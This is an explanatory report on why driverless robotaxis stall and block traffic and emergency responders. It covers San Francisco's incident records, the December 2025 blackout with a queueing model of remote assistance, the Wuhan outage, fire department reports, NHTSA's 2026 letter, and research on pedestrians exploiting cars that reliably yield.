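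On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

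## Why robotaxis stall in traffic, singly and in fleets

Uber's test car in Tempe kept going when it should have braked, but a common complaint about later robotaxis is that they stop in traffic and don't move off again. Usually one car stalls by itself, but on a few occasions dozens have stalled within the same few hours because they shared software, a network or a small team of human helpers.

### Five causes of a stall

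Many stalls begin when an ADS has difficulty interpreting what its sensors have detected, such as police tape, fallen wires or hand signals. A human driver can usually resolve the uncertainty by making eye contact with the officer directing traffic, but a robotaxi may need a remote adviser. San Francisco officials Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) told state regulators in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* that the officer cannot safely leave the junction to talk to an adviser about a single car.

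The second cause is a planning deadlock, in which the ADS perceives the scene correctly but finds no move that its rules allow. For example, two robotaxis that meet on a narrow street might each wait for the other to reverse.

Third, the car may lose its connection to the remote centre. Several American operators design their cars to pull over when this happens, but a car that cannot find a space may stop in a lane.

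Fourth, every remote assistant may be busy even when the connection works. The car then waits in a queue, even if the help it needs would take only seconds.

The last cause is that Waymo does not let its staff drive cars remotely. According to its letter to Senator Markey, this is partly because remote driving is far more sensitive to transmission delays than remote advice is. If advice doesn't get the car going, the stall lasts until someone arrives to move the car, so some stalls are longer than they would be with remote driving.

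People outside the company can rarely tell which cause made a robotaxi stall. Tandon and colleagues sorted 11 incidents by whether perception, planning or control had failed, but they had only public accounts, not the cars' logs. One was a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach. They attributed it to a control failure, though a lost connection could have looked the same to bystanders.

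### San Francisco's records, 2022 to 2023

San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about stopped driverless cars in late May 2022. By the end of the year, the city had received reports of 92 separate incidents, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. SFMTA sent the protest to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Of these incidents, 88% were on streets with public transport and 19% were in intersections. Some callers described drivers mounting the pavement to get past.

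Most of the reports concerned Cruise, which then had permission to run a commercial service with 30 cars, at night and outside the city centre. In 15% of cases (about 14), several Cruise cars had stopped in a cluster, blocking more than one lane and direction of travel. Such clusters would be very unlikely if each car stalled independently. Either something stopped all the cars at once or the first stalled car trapped the others, but the city's letter does not establish which.

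SFMTA warned that the 92 incidents were probably only part of the total, because most happened late at night, when few people were around to see them. It also cautioned that the small number of complaints about Waymo did not prove better performance, since Waymo was driving fewer driverless miles. After Waymo expanded in early 2023, the city received numerous reports about its cars too.

Cruise replied that the stops were an appropriate and safe response. The city answered that a stop that avoids an imminent crash is poor evidence of safe driving if the car's behaviour created the danger. Both could be right about different stops, and the companies had the data to settle the question. But Cruise and Waymo asked the CPUC to keep basic operating data confidential. Nicholson and colleagues showed that Cruise also blacked out the number and duration of its vehicle retrievals in a public filing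 to federal regulators.

By August 2023 the city had counted almost 600 incidents. The cars were not necessarily getting worse, because they were also driving much more. According to the CPUC, driverless passenger services in California averaged less than 10,000 miles per quarter until late 2022 and covered more than 672,000 miles in the summer of 2023. Those figures exclude test driving without passengers, so they do not give a reliable rate of stalls per mile.

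The CPUC approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise in August 2023. Within days its cars caused more blockages, some by freezing at intersections, and Cruise agreed with the Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. The city advised residents to stay at home, and local rail systems reduced service.

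Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car could cross without help, but sometimes it asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo explained in its statement *Autonomously navigating the real world* (December 23, 2025) that it had introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution. They had worked well in smaller outages.

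Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a timeline of the day of the power outage. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours its cars drove through those intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, the company began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. Videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

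Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, which is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Some cars must have stopped more than once, since there were almost twice as many stops as cars. Later accounts, including those of local officials, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

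In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, about 63, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic. At most about 4% of the stops could therefore count as immobilizations under California's new definition.

Waymo added that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals. A car might have been stuck in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stopped vehicle. The company did not say how many stops this explained. It also argued that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop.

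Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop of two minutes or more had happened at one of them, at least three-quarters of the crossings would have had no such stop, so the software could usually handle a dark signal. But the count of long stops leaves out shorter waits, and a car that stands for 90 seconds at a crowded junction can hold up a lot of people.

The city also struggled to reach Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, the head of the city's emergency management department testified (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). A few stalled cars got in the way of emergency crews. Mayor Daniel Lurie said Waymo had responded well once the city told it about the problems, but needed to be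 more proactive (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

### The city hearing and Waymo's changes

At first Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential, including at a conference with the CPUC on January 9, 2026. It released the figure voluntarily three weeks later. On March 2, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, publicly questioned the company.

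Waymo apologized and took responsibility for the gaps in communication. It said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The company would not tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software, but its representative could not commit to that at the hearing.

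One supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo's director of product management answered that their location had made no difference and that the company could increase the supply of assistants to match demand. The claim about location is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second in transmission matters little when a car waits for minutes. The claim about supply is harder to reconcile with the backlog on December 20.

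By then Waymo had changed its software to let staff mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so it can respond sooner. At the hearing, it said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

These changes address the cause of this particular backlog. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's current rulemaking. But Supervisor Myrna Melgar said the company's support system was adequate for daily operations, not for disasters. An earthquake, for example, could fill streets with debris and cause all the cars to request help at once for a different reason.

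### Why fleets fail together

A small team of assistants that seems more than large enough on an ordinary day can be overwhelmed within minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 70 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 140 answers a minute. After each answer, a car drives for a while, sends another request, and stays stopped until it gets a reply.

If each car drives for 100 minutes between requests, the fleet sends about eight requests a minute. About four assistants are busy at any moment, and a car waits only the 30 seconds an assistant takes to answer.

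Now suppose that a blackout makes each car send a new request after one minute of driving. The assistants still can't give more than 140 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 800/140 minutes, or 5.7 minutes, on average. It spends one of those minutes driving and the other 4.7 standing still. When all the assistants are busy, the general formula is:

mean wait = number of cars ÷ answers per minute − minutes of driving between requests

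| Driving time between requests | Assistants' capacity in use | Mean wait, including the answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 6% | 0.5 minutes | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 54% | 0.5 minutes | 38 |
| 4 minutes | 100% | 1.7 minutes | 240 |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 3.7 minutes | 520 |
| 1 minute | 100% | 4.7 minutes | 660 |

The queue stays almost empty until each car needs help about every five minutes, and then it grows quickly. If the cars needed help for unrelated reasons, a fleet averaging eight requests a minute would rarely send more than 20 in a minute, so the queue would almost never grow this way. A blackout can cause a long queue because it gives all the cars the same reason to ask for help.

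The conditions in the last row would produce 1,593 long stops in less than 12 minutes. The real event was much milder, so Waymo's cars must have needed answers far less often than once a minute. The example shows how a queue can form suddenly, but it is not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco.

It also allows a comparison of remedies. In the worst case, doubling the assistants to 140 or removing half the cars from the road would cut the mean wait from 4.7 minutes to 1.9. If better software let the cars drive ten minutes between requests, the wait would fall to half a minute, the time an answer takes. Waymo's decision to reduce requests therefore makes sense, provided it has anticipated the next cause of a surge. Zoox has a more general safeguard. According to its letter to Markey, it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff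 or transfer work to another centre. Waymo also reduced the load by suspending service, but it did so almost an hour after the surge began.

Shared software adds to the problem. SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) argued that one Cruise car's driving error could count as 200 errors if the rest of a 200-car fleet would have made it too. This exaggerates the risk on a normal day, when most of the other cars never meet the same situation, but during a blackout many of them do. Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet with one update.

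Robotaxis can also trap one another. Smith noticed in images of the blackout that some were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. He suggested this may be difficult when a company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. At Waymo, a remote assistant's next request may come from a car on a different street or in a different city. A car that receives a correct answer may still be unable to move because the robotaxi in front of it is waiting for its own answer.

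### What the Senate inquiry found about remote assistance

Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry could have shown how close the companies normally are to this kind of overload, but they withheld the figure needed to calculate it, which is how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it was not material to judging its ADS because the cars settle most of their questions themselves. That may be true of requests in general, but the requests that piled up came from cars uncertain about dark signals, and Waymo told the CPUC that those cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request.

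The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found large differences between the companies. Waymo was the only one with remote assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Only its staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions.

Average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. No federal standard limits these delays for remote assistance. Markey's staff consider long delays a safety risk because an assistant might act on an outdated picture. For stalls, transmission delays matter much less than the wait for a free assistant. In the example above, the queue adds more than four minutes, over 500 times the longest delay May Mobility reported.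 Markey's staff asked the companies how long a car waits before a person begins to help, but published only the transmission delays.

In a letter on March 31, 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, but acknowledged that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. During the blackout, cars requested confirmation as a precaution and stalled when too few people were available to answer, which fits both parts of his argument.

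### The Wuhan outage

The largest comparable stop outside the United States involved Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, in the Chinese city of Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that, according to a traffic officer, at least 100 cars were affected. Police blamed a system failure and said nobody was injured, though online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

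*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours.

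Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central systems, because so many cars had stopped at the same time. Zhu inferred this from outside the company, before Baidu had responded publicly, but the explanation fits the message the passenger heard.

Extra remote assistants would have helped in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars could still reach the remote centre but too few people were there to answer them. If Zhu is right, extra assistants could have done little in the Wuhan outage, because they could not have contacted the cars. Those cars needed to find a safe place to stop without outside help, and Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

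## Blocking ambulances, fire engines and police

A stalled robotaxi can do the most harm when it blocks emergency responders. In San Francisco and Austin, crews have had to reverse out of streets or climb into robotaxis and drive them away. Officials and reporters often group these cases with others in which a robotaxi drove over a fire hose or ignored a police officer, though only some of the incidents they group together result from too much caution.

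### Which cases are overcaution?

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether a car that was more willing to move would have caused less trouble.

- **Blocking a path:** A robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, an ambulance or a station door and stays there. A bolder car would have pulled over, reversed or driven on, so this is overcaution.
- **Not following directions:** A robotaxi fails to understand or obey a police officer or firefighter. Willingness to move is not the issue, because the car does not know what the person wants.
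- **Driving into a scene:** A robotaxi passes cones, tape or hoses and enters an area where crews are working. It needed more caution, not less.

Some incidents involve more than one failure. If a robotaxi drives into a fire scene and stops on a hose, it obstructs the crew, but its original mistake was entering the scene. Staying still may then be safest, since moving could damage the hose or hit a firefighter. The cases below are sorted by the original mistake.

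In 2023, Nicholson and other San Francisco officials similarly distinguished stops that obstructed a fire station or a crew's route from driving that brought a car into an emergency scene or too close to people and equipment.

### The fire department's reports

The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports describe dozens of encounters with driverless cars between April 2022 and August 2023. Officers at the scene wrote the reports, usually within a day or two.

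| Date | What the robotaxi did | Failure | Delay and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2022 | A Cruise car stopped beside a stationary rubbish lorry, which closed the street to a fire engine | Blocking a path | No time recorded; the lorry's driver ran back and moved it |
| March 21, 2023 | Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs | Driving into a scene | No time recorded; Cruise staff took over and the cars backed out; the wire was not live |
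| May 4, 2023 | A driverless car stopped in front of a fire station's doors | Blocking a path | About 3 minutes, by which time the call had been cancelled |
| June 7, 2023 | A Waymo stopped in front of another station | Blocking a path | Over 8 minutes; the engine could not answer a medical call |
| June 12, 2023 | A Cruise car kept driving towards a fire officer who was stopping traffic | Not following directions | The distraction led a reversing fire engine to hit a parked car |
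| June 15, 2023 | A Waymo stopped on a narrow street in front of a rescue crew | Blocking a path | About 4 minutes; the crew reversed and took another route to a medical call |
| July 14, 2023 | A Cruise car stopped where a ladder truck needed to stand at a burning apartment building | Blocking a path | The truck waited 30 seconds, then set up across the street without using its aerial ladder |
| August 5, 2023 | A Waymo drove between a burning car and a fire engine, and stopped | Driving into a scene | Firefighters had to carry a hose around it; a crew moved it by hand |

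The engine in the April 2022 case was on its way to a three-alarm fire, according to SFMTA.

In several of the blocking cases, the fire engine's warning lights seem to have kept the robotaxi in place. On August 21, 2023, a Cruise car stopped outside a station and blocked a ladder truck from leaving. The car drove off only after the crew turned off all the truck's lights. That June, a Waymo stopped on a freeway as an engine approached, and the crew turned off their lights so that it would continue. Turning off the lights does not always work, and it is a poor remedy because other drivers lose their warning that a fire engine is coming. On another call, the Cruise car in front stayed put after the crew turned off their lights, and the truck had to drive over construction cones to get past.

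The problem seems to have outlasted Cruise. In July 2026, a fire department spokesman described engines standing "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had noticed the siren and stopped, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A good driver who hears a siren gets out of the way before stopping.

Remote staff did not always help. In April 2023, a Waymo car met a ladder truck on a street too narrow for both. The truck's officer asked a remote worker to send the car into the driveway beside it. The worker agreed, but the car did not move and the truck had to back out. A few days later, a firefighter got into the driver's seat of a Waymo car that was blocking a narrow street, but a company representative refused to let the firefighter move it.

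Most of the timed delays lasted between one and ten minutes. Many of the calls were building alarms that turned out to be minor or that another crew had already dealt with. The reports are good evidence that crews lost time, but they rarely record what happened to the patient or the building, so they provide little evidence of the delays' effects.

### The ambulance dispute of August 2023

Two of the reports blame robotaxis for contributing to a death. On the night of August 14, 2023, an ambulance crew went to a pedestrian with life-threatening injuries on Harrison Street, a one-way street with four lanes. The man lay in the two left lanes, where a fire engine and a police car shielded him from traffic. According to the crew, two Cruise cars were stopped in the two right lanes.

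The crew wrote that after loading the patient, they could not leave until they found a police officer to move the police car. They believed that the delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to the outcome. The man died in hospital 20 to 30 minutes after he arrived.

Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) describes footage that the company shared with reporters. One Cruise car appeared to leave before the crew had loaded the patient. The other stayed in the right lane until after the ambulance had gone, but other vehicles, including another ambulance, passed it on the right. The patient's ambulance passed the stopped car about 90 seconds after the crew had loaded him.

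The two accounts disagree on whether there was a usable way out. If the footage is accurate, the Cruise cars delayed the departure by at most 90 seconds, and probably less, since the crew may have needed some of that time to get ready. The footage does not show whether the cars had slowed the crew's arrival. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said access to the patient was the problem. A senior officer asked how long the crew had been delayed, but the reports give no figure.

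According to the AI Incident Database, a city bus with a human driver had hit the man, and city officials later said that the delay from Cruise's robotaxis did not contribute to his death. If the cars blocked the exit at all, this was a case of overcautious stopping, but nobody has shown that it contributed to his death.

Three days after the ambulance call, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and a passenger went to hospital. The next day, August 18, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated that month's incidents, and Cruise agreed. The cut followed a collision as well as blocked streets, though it is sometimes remembered as a penalty for stalling.

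### The Austin shooting

On March 1, 2026, a gunman attacked a bar in downtown Austin. Three people died and more than a dozen were injured. A Waymo stopped in the road as ambulances were arriving.

A bystander's video shows a Waymo robotaxi blocking the road for more than a minute while an ambulance turns around (Natario, 2026, *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*). A police officer then got in and drove the car away. Police later said this took a few minutes.

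The ambulance service confirmed to Axios that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access, but said this had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Its chief gave a reason in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*: the service sent more than 20 units, and the first help arrived within 57 seconds. The same stop would have mattered more in a place with only one ambulance nearby.

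This was a clear case of blocking a path, but Austin's crews had other complaints. At a city council meeting in April, they said driverless cars had several times disregarded officers directing traffic, and had driven through flooded roads, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). Making cars stop less readily would not fix either problem. Waymo did not attend the meeting, but said it had given officials a confidential account of the shooting response and would improve its emergency procedures.

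Officers have had to move Waymos in other emergencies. TechCrunch found at least six cases up to March 2026 in which responders had to take control of a Waymo, according to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

### NHTSA's letter of July 8, 2026

Four months after the shooting, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

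Morrison called this a functional insufficiency and wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". In ISO 21448 terms, they are a known triggering condition, so developers can be expected to test for them. Morrison also treated blocking a responder as a safety problem in itself, which the usual definitions of a minimal risk condition do not.

The letter covers both too much caution and too little, so developers cannot satisfy it by making their cars generally more or less cautious. A car that stops sooner when it detects flashing lights will enter fewer fire scenes but may block more fire engines. As an alternative, one San Francisco officer suggested in a 2023 report that the cars avoid emergency scenes by going around the block, as most people do.

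Morrison asked for meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule, since it sets no performance standard and names no company. In mid-July, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the issue and that Waymo had declined to comment.

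Neither the agency nor the developers appear to have published the outcome of the meetings. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but it concerns school buses (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency has started work on performance standards and guidance for automated vehicles, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, does not mention whether they will cover emergency scenes.

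Before the letter, Waymo had often answered such complaints by pointing to its training for emergency crews. It had trained 2,500 responders by mid-2023 and more than 35,000 by spring 2026, according to the WIRED article *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Training can help a crew move a stuck car faster but does not stop the car from getting stuck. San Francisco's departments objected in 2023 that the sessions took up their time without addressing current problems, and that it was the cars that needed better training.

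### What a minute costs

A minute's delay makes almost no difference to a patient with a sprained ankle, but it matters a great deal to one whose heart has stopped in a way that an electric shock could correct. A common rule of thumb in resuscitation training is that such a patient's chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without a shock or chest compressions, or by about 3 to 4 points a minute if a bystander gives compressions.

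Fires also get worse with time. San Francisco's fire department told regulators that a fire can double in size in one minute. Engineers often model the heat output of a growing fire as rising with the square of its age. Under this model, a fire about two and a half minutes old roughly doubles its output in the next minute, while a five-minute-old fire's output grows by 44%. One long delay therefore adds more heat output than several short delays with the same total length. If crews would otherwise reach each fire when it is five minutes old, one eight-minute delay adds about 1.6 times as much heat output as eight one-minute delays at separate fires combined.

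An analyst who uses an average cost per minute of delay can easily miss the worst cases. Suppose that robotaxis block 1,000 emergency calls for two minutes each, and that ten of these calls are cardiac arrests in which survival falls by 8 percentage points a minute. The delays would cause 1.6 deaths on average. An analyst who treated them as ordinary traffic delays, with four people in each emergency vehicle, would count only 133 lost person-hours.

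A small set of incident reports can mislead in the same way. With the same invented numbers, a log of 70 blocked calls would have about an even chance of containing no cardiac arrests, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.11. A city could therefore collect 70 reports without one proven death even if the risk were real. San Francisco is in roughly this position, and its reports are equally weak evidence that the delays are harmless and that they have killed anyone.

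### How often does it happen?

San Francisco's fire department had about 50 written reports for 2023 by early August, and after the ambulance dispute it cited more than 70 cases. Mission Local (2023) found that crews had written the vast majority of the first 55 reports in May or later, as the companies expanded. Part of the rise may come from better reporting, because in late April a senior officer noted that many incidents were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up. In July 2026, the department said it had 31 internal documents on such incidents, but it is unclear what period they cover.

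These counts are hard to turn into a rate. SFCTA (2023) estimated that driverless cars covered 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, or 0.2% of all driving in the city. The estimate assumes that Cruise and Waymo did all their California driving there, and it predates most of the reports. The companies did not disclose how often their cars had impeded responders.

A rate per emergency call would be more useful, and it would probably be low. The city's busiest fire engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, so even if all 50 reports from early 2023 had involved that engine, robotaxis would have interfered with fewer than 1% of its annual calls.

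Human drivers also block emergency vehicles. California fines them $490 for failing to yield, but the fire department's reports do not include how often this happens. Human-driven vehicles also contributed to some of the robotaxi cases. The rubbish lorry in April 2022 blocked the street as much as the Cruise car did, and the police car on Harrison Street was also in the ambulance's way, but people moved the lorry and the police car when the crews needed to get through. A fair comparison would have to include both the number of obstructions and how long each one lasted.

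## Traffic cones, pranks and pedestrians who exploit the stop

If a robotaxi reliably stops for anyone in front of it, anyone on the street can decide when it stops and how long its passengers stay there. Some people use this only to cross the road a little sooner, but others have used it in protests and pranks, or to frighten a passenger.

### The crosswalk game

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyse encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars. It treats each encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does.

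The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can yield or keep going. The next table shows the seconds lost in each outcome, using invented numbers. Whoever gives way loses ten seconds. A collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing ten million seconds, or about four months, and a tenth as bad for the people in the car.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 10 | Pedestrian loses 10,000,000, car loses 1,000,000 |
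| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 10, car loses 10 | Pedestrian loses 10, car loses 0 |

If the chance that the car keeps going is *q*, the pedestrian loses 10,000,000 × *q* seconds on average by crossing and ten by waiting. Crossing is better only if *q* is below one in a million. Nobody can be that sure of a human driver, who might be drunk or looking at a phone, so it makes sense to wait even with the right of way. If the car is certain to stop, *q* is zero and crossing is always better. The car's best response to a crossing pedestrian is to yield, so it loses ten seconds each time.

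One way to win a game of chicken is to convince the other side that you will never swerve. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball explained that a law-abiding car cannot do this, so pedestrians have a reason to step out unpredictably. For the same reason, he expected cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane and automated cars to cut in front of one another.

The argument assumes that the car is certain to yield, that the pedestrian knows this, that nobody punishes the pedestrian, and that courtesy does not hold the pedestrian back.

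### How people behave around driverless vehicles

A car is certain to stop in time only if it has enough room, a limit Millard-Ball accepts. If a car at 25 mph begins braking half a second after a person steps out, and slows at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop. Braking alone would not keep it from hitting someone who steps out 10 metres ahead.

His analysis also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognize by their sensors. If they looked like other cars and made up a tenth of traffic, *q* for an approaching car would fall by only a tenth, and pedestrians would still do better to wait.

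In field studies, few people have behaved as if they were certain that the vehicle would stop. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed about 23 hours of video from driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Only five of the 516 interactions they classified involved a pedestrian or cyclist "testing" the shuttle, for example by stepping into its path. People crossed ahead of a shuttle 186 times and stopped to let one pass 37 times. At zebra crossings in Trikala, pedestrians stopped for the shuttle three times as often as the statistical baseline predicted, even though they should have had priority.

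The 186 crossings are not good evidence of exploitation, because people also cross in front of human drivers. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites research in which 60 to 65% of pedestrians at unmarked crossing points did not wait for human-driven vehicles to pass. Hulse also tested Millard-Ball's prediction by observing people around driverless shuttle pods in a shared space in London. People crossed boldly at first, but this boldness faded, and they usually gave way when they and a pod passed each other. In a separate survey of 267 people, respondents did not consider pedestrians less vulnerable around automated vehicles. Hulse concluded that people were not taking undue risks and seemed uncertain and uncomfortable.

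Both studies took place during early trials of small shuttles, when people had little experience of them. Pedestrians who meet robotaxis every day have had more time to learn that the cars stop. Visible yielding may also encourage crossing. A literature table in *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes a study of 319 jaywalkers in Nanjing, who were more likely to rush across when a vehicle was slowing, stopping or swerving. It is unclear which caused which, since drivers also slow down when someone rushes across.

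People may keep exploiting a car that always gives way if they face no consequences. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment in which each participant played 20 rounds against a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge and earned more the faster they crossed. In the control group, the car always backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge, even when the car had the right of way. About 85% of participants took advantage of this at least once, and those in the control group usually kept doing so.

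In the other group, if a participant forced the car off the bridge, it responded in the next round by crossing very slowly while sounding its horn, which cut the participant's maximum earnings from 13 cents to 2. Most participants in this group who had bullied the car stopped doing so after a few rounds.

Courtesy alone had little effect. Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's driving was fair, so many of them evidently knew they were treating it unfairly. But this was an anonymous game with small sums of money and no physical danger, so it probably exaggerates how unfairly people would behave on a street.

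Drivers have also exploited real test cars. In 2019 Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, said people bullied its cars because the cars would let them (NOLN's *People Are Bullying Uber's Self-Driving Cars*). According to Gizmodo, he described drivers who followed the cars closely or ignored their right of way at four-way stops. He gave no figures for how often this happened.

The game describes an incentive better than it predicts behaviour, even when both players are human. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* studied 32 driver-pedestrian pairs in linked simulators. Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

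### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle can also get stuck among people who are not trying to exploit it. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied a robot travelling through a crowd, whose planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists. They called this the freezing robot problem.

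Growing uncertainty about where pedestrians will be is one cause of overcautious stopping. If the planner's estimate of a person's walking speed could be off by half a metre per second either way, the range of possible positions is one metre long after one second and six metres long after six. A few overlapping ranges can block the whole path ahead.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if its planner predicts each person's path perfectly. For example, a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot leaves no gap. A human would keep walking and the group would part, but the planner cannot find this solution because it assumes that the robot's movements don't affect the group's.

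Trautman's remedy is to predict all the paths together, including the robot's own. The method multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths, then multiplies the result by a spacing factor for every pair at every moment:

spacing factor = 1 − *α* exp(−*d*/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much closeness lowers the factor. The factor is almost 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − *α* when they touch, so combinations of paths that nearly collide become improbable. The most probable combination may then be one in which the group parts and the robot goes through. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, and the planner recalculates with new observations.

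Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 runs, the robot tried to cross six metres of floor, controlled by one of several planners or by a person. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

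The planner that predicted people separately was unsafe in 63% of its runs, often because it made the robot creep along the walls. The most developed cooperative planner was unsafe in 19%. A third planner, which only slowed or stopped for people, was always safe, but the robot stopped moving forward in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Even the cooperative planner was no longer safe above 0.8 people per square metre.

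A car cannot rely on people to make room as readily as a small indoor robot can, because the consequences of a wrong prediction are much worse. Cooperative planning, which counts on people making room, also fails when someone deliberately gets in the way. In one study, a diner noticed a robot turning on the spot as it searched for a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it. The researchers called this the "robot dance".

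### The San Francisco coning campaign

In July 2023 an anonymous group of street activists called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars in San Francisco. It posted videos and encouraged others to join in. State regulators were about to decide whether the two companies could expand their paid services.

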